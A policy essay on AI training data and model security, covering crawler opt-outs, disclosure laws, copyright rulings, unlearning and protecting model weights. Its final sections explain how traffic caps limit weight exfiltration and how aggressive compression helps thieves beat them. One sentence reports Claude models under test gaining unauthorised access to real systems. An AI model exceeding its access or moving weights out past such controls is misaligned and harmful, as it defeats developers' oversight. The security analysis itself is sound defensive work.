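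European law gives these requests more force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rights holder opts out. Opt-outs for online works must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes despite an opt-out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 commits them to obeying robots.txt.

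An opt-out does not automatically apply to copies that crawlers have already made. The Swiss institutions that built Apertus, an open-weight model released in September 2025, chose to apply opt-outs retroactively, removing pages from older crawls if the site had since barred AI crawlers. They could do this because they still had the text and knew where each page had come from.

### Blocking and charging crawlers

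A website can also refuse to send its pages to AI crawlers. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors and carries traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Site owners could turn the block off.

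Blocking works well against a crawler that gives its real name, but a disguised one may get through. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its crawler (Chowdhury 2026, *terms.txt*). A new standard called Web Bot Auth lets a crawler sign its requests with a cryptographic key, which proves who operates it. Signatures protect crawlers that use them from impersonation, but they cannot force a disguised crawler to identify itself.

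Some crawlers collect pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks them to withhold training data also stops them collecting its pages for search. These crawlers made up 36.6 per cent of verified crawler traffic on Cloudflare's network in September 2026. Google uses one, and Weiss and colleagues attribute about 88 per cent of websites' referral visits to Google. Most sites would therefore lose too many visitors if they blocked it. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that Cloudflare would treat such crawlers according to all their purposes from 15 September, so a customer that blocked training would also block Google's search crawler.

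Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. Sites can now use a setting to refuse AI training while still letting in the mixed crawlers of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare calls these crawlers "Accountable" because their operators meet its conditions or have given dates for doing so. One condition is a clear way to opt out of training. Google and Apple already honour such opt-outs, but Microsoft's support for them in robots.txt was still pending, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026). Cloudflare's recommended settings for new sites without advertising now allow training.

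Site owners can therefore once again only ask the most important search companies not to train on their pages. Google's crawler, for example, still receives the page, and the owner has to trust Google not to use it for training. This is a sensible compromise for a site that needs visitors, and Google has more to lose from breaking a public promise than an anonymous crawler does, but the owner cannot see whether Google keeps that promise.

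Sites can also charge crawlers instead of blocking them. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, in private testing since July 2025, lets a site ask a crawler for payment before serving a page. Chowdhury proposes an open version that any site could run without Cloudflare, with a sample price for training of $0.002 a request. At that price, a complete crawl of a million articles would earn $2,000, however many people later used the model. Cloudflare has since begun to experiment with payment by use, because an AI company can crawl an article once and use it a thousand times (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Payment by use suits a chatbot that looks up articles to answer questions, but it is harder to apply to training because developers have no simple way to tell which articles contributed to an answer.

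Larger publishers negotiate licences, and Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They credit tools like Cloudflare's with giving publishers leverage, a claim that also helps Cloudflare sell those tools. Whether an AI company needs a licence depends partly on how courts apply copyright law to training. A licence can restrict a known company that wants to keep buying, but Chowdhury concedes that no web protocol can control what a recipient does with a page once they have it.

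Withdrawing data is even harder. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative whose members can remove their work from its archive. There is no equivalent way to remove work from a model that has already trained on it.

### What developers have to disclose

A law can make developers report training data that outsiders cannot count. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, whether the developer used licensed, user or machine-generated data, and the websites that supplied the most text. Large developers must list the top 10 per cent of the domains they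 crawled, ranked by amount of content.

The template requires much less detail about quantity. For text, a developer chooses among three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so the developer of a small experimental model and the developer of one close to the frontier could both choose it. Such broad ranges protect trade secrets, but nobody could use them to enforce a limit on data. The list of domains is more useful, because a publisher can look for its own domain.

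California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers may give the number as a general range. OpenAI's summary describes broad categories, such as publicly available material and data from partners, rather than listing individual datasets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

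The makers of Apertus published a summary of its training data in the EU's format along with the model. They had less to lose by disclosing it because they had already made the data reproducible. The most informative disclosures may therefore come from developers whose data outsiders could examine anyway.

### Small datasets with dangerous uses

Most of these difficulties come from the size of web data and the number of people who already have it. A small dataset held by only a few laboratories is easier to count and withhold, because those laboratories can know who has a copy, and a developer who is refused access cannot replace it by crawling the web.

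Biologists already restrict some data for other reasons. The US National Institutes of Health keeps much human genetic data in repositories that researchers must apply to use, and in April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from accessing them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a February 2026 paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes five "biosecurity data levels" to address dangerous pathogens. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect traits such as how easily it spreads.

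Such a system would need someone to decide which results are dangerous, ideally before publication, and to vet researchers without shutting out those at less famous institutions. It could do little about data already in public databases. It would work best for data from new experiments, because the laboratory can still choose who receives the data first.

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of its own model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a two-stage filter. A program first searched each document for terms on a biology list and passed any document with two or more of them to a small language model, which classified whether the document was really about the dangerous topics. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about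 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on a test that did not let them compare the possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning (further training) the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps.

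The experiment has limits. The models had only 6.9 billion weights, and each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The tests used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a determined attacker could run a much longer one. Filtering seems to work for specific facts but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn from many sources.

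O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data rather than paying for chips. The set of questions and documents they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and users must register to download the documents. If this is right, filtering and restricted access strengthen each other, because attackers can teach a filtered model only what they can obtain.

When data withheld from a model's training is public, others can add it later. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability.

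Filtering is weaker still if the user can supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, it answered well. A separate technique that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by training a filtered model for everybody and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for researchers it has vetted. But anyone who has the documents can connect them to an open-weight model.

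## What rights do data owners have over training and the finished model?

An owner who could not keep a crawler out may still be able to sue the company that sent it. Courts in the United States and Europe have begun to rule on these claims. Most cases concern whether a developer may copy a work to train on it, and a few concern whether the finished weights contain a copy. An owner who wins a case about training will probably get money, but a win over the weights might let the owner stop the developer from offering the model.

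### Rights in data

| Right | What it covers | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Wording, pictures and other original expression | Facts, ideas and style |
| EU database right | A collection that took a substantial investment to assemble | The same facts, if someone gathers them independently |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | Anyone who never agreed |
| Trade secrecy | Valuable information that its holder keeps secret | Information that others discover themselves or that becomes public |
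| Privacy law | Data about an identifiable person | Data about anything else |

None of these rights amounts to owning a fact. If a newspaper spends months finding out that a chemical plant has been leaking, copyright stops a competitor from reprinting the article, but not from reporting the leak in its own words the same day. The US Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that the work of collecting facts does not give the collector a copyright in them. The EU protects that work for 15 years through its database right, which has no American equivalent. Privacy law gives people some say over who uses their addresses, but does not make the addresses their property.

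Copyright law restricts copying, and training on a text involves copying all of it first. Developers argue that models learn facts and patterns, which nobody owns. To justify the copying, European developers usually rely on the exception for text and data mining, and American developers on the fair use defence. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Much depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

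### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in judicial opinions. A start-up called ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing search tool, but Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). ROSS then trained its tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had written using the headnotes. In February 2025 a trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision, in the first American appeal ruling on fair use in AI training.

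National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the judges found ROSS had used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law, and could have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," they wrote. They also found harm to Westlaw's business and to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Only the nature of the work, which was mostly factual, favoured ROSS.

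ROSS argued that copyright in headnotes would give Thomson Reuters a monopoly over the law. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains that the judges disagreed because anyone can still read the opinions. A competitor that trained only on the opinions would owe Thomson Reuters nothing.

The ruling offers limited support for claims against chatbots. The judges distinguished the case from disputes over generative AI because ROSS's tool returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. The case now goes back to Delaware for a trial on the remaining issues, including damages. ROSS no longer operates, so Thomson Reuters may not collect much.

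### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to develop its chatbot, Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Anthropic had bought some of the books in print, cut them up, scanned them and destroyed the originals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), and Alsup allowed this too.

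Judge Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than 7 million pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. Anthropic had kept copies even after deciding not to train on them, which made the library a separate use with no new purpose. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that Alsup left open whether a company may pirate a book only to train on it.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each, or $2,900 after $101 million in lawyers' fees. The 482,000 works equal only about 7 per cent of the number of files Anthropic downloaded, because many files were duplicates and the settlement list included only works that met conditions such as registration with the US Copyright Office. Owners had claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the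 listed works by April, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and datasets that remain in its systems. It does not have to destroy any models, so they keep anything they learned from the books. Alsup had found nothing unlawful in the training, and the authors had not claimed that Claude's answers copied their books, so they had little basis for demanding that Anthropic destroy the weights.

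The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over its conduct up to 25 August 2025. It does not release claims over Claude's outputs or over books missing from the list. Some owners who opted out are suing separately.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided a similar case about Llama, Meta's family of language models. He also found the training highly transformative, so the thirteen authors suing Meta needed strong evidence of harm to their market. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that they had none, and Meta won. But Chhabria limited the ruling to those authors and wrote that copying for training will often be illegal, so companies will generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

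Chhabria was mainly concerned about market dilution. A model trained on romance novels might never repeat a sentence from them, yet it could produce thousands of new novels that draw away their readers. Alsup thought this was no different from teaching schoolchildren to write well, since they may also grow up to compete with the authors whose books taught them. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no child can write so many books so cheaply. His argument is stronger, but it needs evidence of lost sales, and dilution is hard to trace to any one model or book.

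Courts also disagree about whether to count lost licence fees as harm to the owner. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles her to one, which is the question in dispute. The Third Circuit did count them, but for a use it considered barely transformative.

Meta still faces a claim that it uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders usually also upload. According to TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*, Meta replies that uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. On 19 October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to name everyone who decided to download two pirate libraries or to use BitTorrent to do so. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted,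 according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). The authors suing Meta have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### The next American rulings

Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* describes a hearing on 21 October 2026, at which the publishers said that users had asked Claude for new lyrics nearly 120,000 times in six months. Anthropic replied that the publishers could not name one specific instance of harm to their market. Anthropic had also analysed a sample of 5 million conversations and found that more than 83 per cent of the requests that led Claude to reproduce the disputed lyrics came from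 the publishers or their representatives, according to Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026).

Anthropic's figure suggests that few ordinary users get copies of existing songs from Claude, but it is irrelevant to dilution. The publishers' figure is relevant, but a request for a new song is not a lost sale. The judge, Eumi Lee, also questioned whether Claude's lyrics threaten the publishers' market at all. *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Lee called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a further hearing on 30 October.

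On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that its training was fair use. The US Justice Department supported OpenAI and its partner Microsoft against *The New York Times*, arguing that restrictions on training could help foreign competitors, according to Curry's *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini*. That argument is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it is hard to fit into any of the four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use.

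### Do the weights contain copies?

The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights was trained on 40 terabytes of text, and its weights take up 200 gigabytes, or 1/200 as much space. Text doesn't compress nearly that well, so the weights cannot hold all of it. But they can hold parts of it, especially passages that appeared many times in the training data, and researchers have extracted such passages from several models.

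GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine famous songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them almost word for word when users asked simple questions, such as what the chorus was. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns and that the answers depend on users' prompts and on random choices during text generation. The court ruled on 11 November 2025 that a work fixed as numerical probabilities is still a copy, as Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains. It therefore found that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both in the model's weights and in ChatGPT's answers.

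The court also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* says the judges read the exception as covering temporary copies for analysis, not lasting copies inside a model. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the model's answers.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images, a photo library, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training, but it said none of the copying took place in the UK. Getty could not prove otherwise and dropped its claim over training, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. It also dropped its claim over the pictures Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced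 them.

That left Getty arguing that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could in principle be intangible, as a model is. But Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work. Smith found that Stable Diffusion never had.

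The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. European law gives owners control over reproduction "in any form", which easily covers a song encoded as numbers, whereas Smith had to apply a British provision on importing infringing copies. GEMA could also show the Munich judges outputs with nearly complete lyrics. By the end of the London trial, Getty no longer relied on any output as proof of infringement.

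A language model may hold copies of works even though, as OpenAI correctly says, it calculates probabilities. A JPEG file also consists of numbers, from which software rebuilds a picture with some detail lost. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the Munich court made this comparison in 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno and openly contradicted the Getty judgment. It makes sense to ask separately for each work whether the model holds a copy. If a short prompt reliably produces a whole song, the song must be in the weights in some form, but the evidence is much weaker if the user has to type in half the lyrics first. Most owners will fail this test, because a model can't reproduce most of its training data. In the Kadrey case, even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books got no more than about 50 words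 of any of them from Llama.

Whether weights contain copies of the training data also affects how far owners' rights reach across borders. If they don't, a developer can train in a country with permissive rules and sell the model everywhere else, and owners in those other countries can object only to particular outputs. If they do, everyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy, and an owner could sue wherever that happens. Blocking certain prompts would not be enough, because it stops the output but leaves the copy in the weights.

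Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reports that OpenAI has appealed and says the judgment rests on a misunderstanding of how its models work. On 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

The EU's Court of Justice may avoid ruling on training for now. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google trained its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and reused them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the court not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. He added that the mining exception in principle allows training if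 the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026). His reading is compatible with the Munich judgment if the exception covers the copies a developer makes to train a model but not those that remain in the weights.

Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that look up articles to answer questions. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he thinks a chatbot may infringe if it gets around a paywall or reuses so much of an article's expression that nobody needs to read the original, though it may still report the facts. Landauro and Foo (2026) write in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the court usually follows its advisers and will rule in the coming months.

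### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies delete models as well as data. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had used some of its customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the wrongly kept photos, the face data and the models it had built with them.

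WW, formerly Weight Watchers, used a weight-loss app to collect data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the data along with any algorithms built on it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters and flagged innocent customers. Its 2023 settlement barred it from using the technology for five years and required it to delete the images and any models made from them.

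These orders keep a company from profiting from data it had no right to use. They would be much harder to impose on a large language model. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate, and such a model is expensive to replace. Retraining the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model would take about 4.2 million H100-hours, or about $8 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, and the developer would lose its sales in the meantime. A judge might hesitate to order deletion over a few thousand articles among billions of pages.

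American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed when it sued in 2023. That request would be stronger if American judges agreed with the Munich court that weights can contain copies. But an order would cover only the copies the defendant holds, and a developer that has published its weights cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

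### Removing one person's data

European privacy law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. A company can delete a customer's row from a database in seconds, but a model has no such row to delete. Each training step shifts every weight slightly and builds on the shifts before it, so nobody can later find one person's contribution and subtract it.

The only sure way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which is impractical at $8 million a request. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into, say, 100 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If a person's data is in only one part, the developer retrains one small model at a hundredth of the cost. But 100 models each trained on 1 per cent of the text are usually worse than one trained on all of it, and a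 well-known person's name will appear in all 100 parts, so every model would have to be retrained.

Developers can also train a finished model a little further so that it stops giving certain information. This takes little compute, but it may only hide the information, and a little fine-tuning could bring it back, as it does with the safeguards added late that O'Brien and colleagues describe. A company that keeps its weights private can add a filter that blocks answers about a particular person, which keeps her information from the public but does not remove it from the model.

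Regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data to erase, much as courts in Munich and London disagree about copyright. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data is insignificant. It added that regulators could in some cases order a developer to erase the model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users could object before training began, which is far more useful to them than a right to erasure afterwards.

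### Payment after the fact

Since data cannot be returned once a model has trained on it, some people conclude that owners' only realistic control is to be paid afterwards. Judge Lee's March 2025 decision in the lyrics case supports this view. She refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued. Other developers were buying licences, so a court could put a price on any harm and award it later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. The licences that help owners prove market harm therefore also make it harder for them to stop the training.

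Developers and their supporters object to paying for training data at all. They argue that a model learns patterns from billions of texts rather than selling any of them, and that requiring permission would hold back a useful technology. Music industry groups reply in a brief filed by Pryor Cashman (2026) that machine-made songs divert royalties from the songs used in training, and that large technology companies already license music on a large scale. Those licences weaken the claim that licensing is impractical for music, where a few companies hold the rights to many songs, but they are less relevant to web pages, which have millions of owners.

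The Bartz settlement is the best evidence that owners can get paid, but Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. At an assumed $20 each, one copy of every listed book would have cost less than $10 million, about 1/150 of the settlement, so developers have a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them. Under Alsup's reasoning, though, a developer that buys a book can train on it without the author's permission and owes the author nothing more, however many people use the model.

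Data owners have more say over what a model produces. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed, with the court's approval, to maintain safeguards against reproducing the publishers' lyrics. The Munich court has forbidden Suno to produce close imitations of six songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. Restrictions like these work while the developer runs the model on its own servers, and a data owner can test them by prompting the model.

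Payment also depends on proof of use. The plaintiffs in Bartz could search lists of pirated files for their own books, but Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles. The European Publishers Council complains in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) that publishers lack the information they need to enforce their rights. The EU's training summaries mainly help the largest sites, and a small publisher may never find out whether it has a claim.

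## Can model weights be kept from being copied?

A developer can control who has access to its model weights only while every copy stays on guarded machines. Once one copy gets out, whoever has it can make more, and the developer can't undo that. For example, a court order that stops the developer's model from reproducing song lyrics has no effect on a copy run by a stranger.

Thieves have good reason to want a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. With both, the thief can use the model without the developer's safeguards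 or monitoring.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in sizes of up to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread through BitTorrent. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

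Meta could refuse to send the leaker any more models, but that would not delete the copies already made. Securing its own servers would not have prevented the leak, because Meta had already sent the file to many people outside the company. If a developer sends its weights to 1,000 researchers, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

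RAND counts one case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, LLaMA, and "arguably" a second. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases, the developer had shared the weights with outsiders.

The short list of known cases is weak evidence that developers' own servers are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND says that most intrusions by the best-resourced hackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the security officials it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

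### How fast a terabyte can leave

The size of model weights helps the defender. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so a thief has to move the file. The main idea behind a new training method is harder to contain, because an engineer can memorise it and explain it to someone else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such ideas generally can't be isolated in one digital file.

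Mistral (2026) lists its model Mistral Large 4 as having 1.05 trillion weights. Anyone may download it, so nobody needs to steal it, but it makes a good example because companies that keep their weights private seldom publish the size. At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10¹² bits. The time it takes to leave a data centre is

time = file size in bits ÷ speed of the connection in bits per second.

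Copying 1,050 gigabytes of model weights takes 14 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and almost 10 days over one capped at 10 megabits a second. A security team could easily miss the first transfer until it was over, but would have more than a week to notice the second and cut the connection.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary" caps on the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights, and says that its security systems can block traffic when they detect an unusual flow. The company expected eventually to set the caps so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being caught. It also found that setting the caps forced it to learn where its data was going.

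A cap of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data would still allow about 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes a token. Pictures, speech and especially video need far more bandwidth, so adding any of these features gives an attacker more room to hide stolen weights in the traffic. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought they were an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly harm legitimate use.

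Caps also work less well if the thief can shrink the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a compressed model ordinarily has to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with extra training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is about 14-fold (they call it 16-fold). They then trained it on 1 billion tokens, compared with the 7 trillion its developer had used. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge was only 1.6 per cent lower than the original model's.

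Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 would take about a day and a half to send over the capped connection, instead of almost 10 days. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so the chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 10 per cent, the thief has a 36 per cent chance of finishing with the full file and an 86 per cent chance with the compressed one.

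The evidence for large models is thinner. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink to a tenth of a bit per weight, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on a test of what the repaired model can do. They did test a model with 7 billion weights at 1.52 bits each. It scored 48.5 per cent on the general-knowledge test, compared with the roughly 70 per cent its developer had reported for the original, though they gave it much less repair training than the smaller model. A developer should assume that a thief can shrink the file several-fold, but 100-fold compression of a frontier model is still conjecture.

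### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
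|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, logs of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Encryption in use, traffic limits built into hardware |
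| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another, since a company that guards its main servers perfectly could still have its weights copied from a forgotten backup.

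The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop everybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The levels are a useful common scale, but the upper end rests on contested judgement, so a company with every SL4 measure in place could not be sure of stopping the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

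### What developers have reached

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls protecting its weights, primarily against sophisticated non-state attackers. This is close to the aim of SL3, but the company said it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies as a group at about the same point, judging their security "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It warns that attackers with greater resources could still steal models whose hacking abilities may rival those of the most sophisticated human groups. Neither assessment is as good as an inspection, but publishing enough detail for outsiders to check a company's defences would also help attackers.

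A critic's post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that model weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, which the critic takes to include teams at those cloud companies, whose staff can reach the machines. Anthropic's deputy head of security replied to the post. The "probably" in the title is appropriate because the critic was inferring the weakness from outside, but the general point is right that a developer that rents its chips also depends on the cloud company's security.

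Companies have set higher targets. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes separate recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that these include SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. An industry-wide recommendation does not bind any one company, and a company that is alone in paying for SL4 may fall behind its competitors.

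As AI gets better at hacking, any given level of security becomes harder to maintain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, identifies cyber capability as the biggest reason for the changes in the report, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

### Fewer people and fewer readable copies

The simplest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Restricting access mainly hampers research, because engineers who study or adjust a trained model need to use its weights all the time, and researchers who need permission for every experiment will run fewer of them.

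RAND's compromise is to let researchers use a model without being able to copy it. They can send it inputs and run approved experiments through a program that never gives them the weights file. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so a thief inside the company would need a second person to collude or to approve the request carelessly. The possible insiders now include AI agents that work on developers' systems, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

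Encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, because a thief who copies them without the key gets only scrambled numbers. But a chip can't run a model on encrypted weights at a reasonable speed, so the server has to decrypt them first, and somebody who controls the server at that point can read them.

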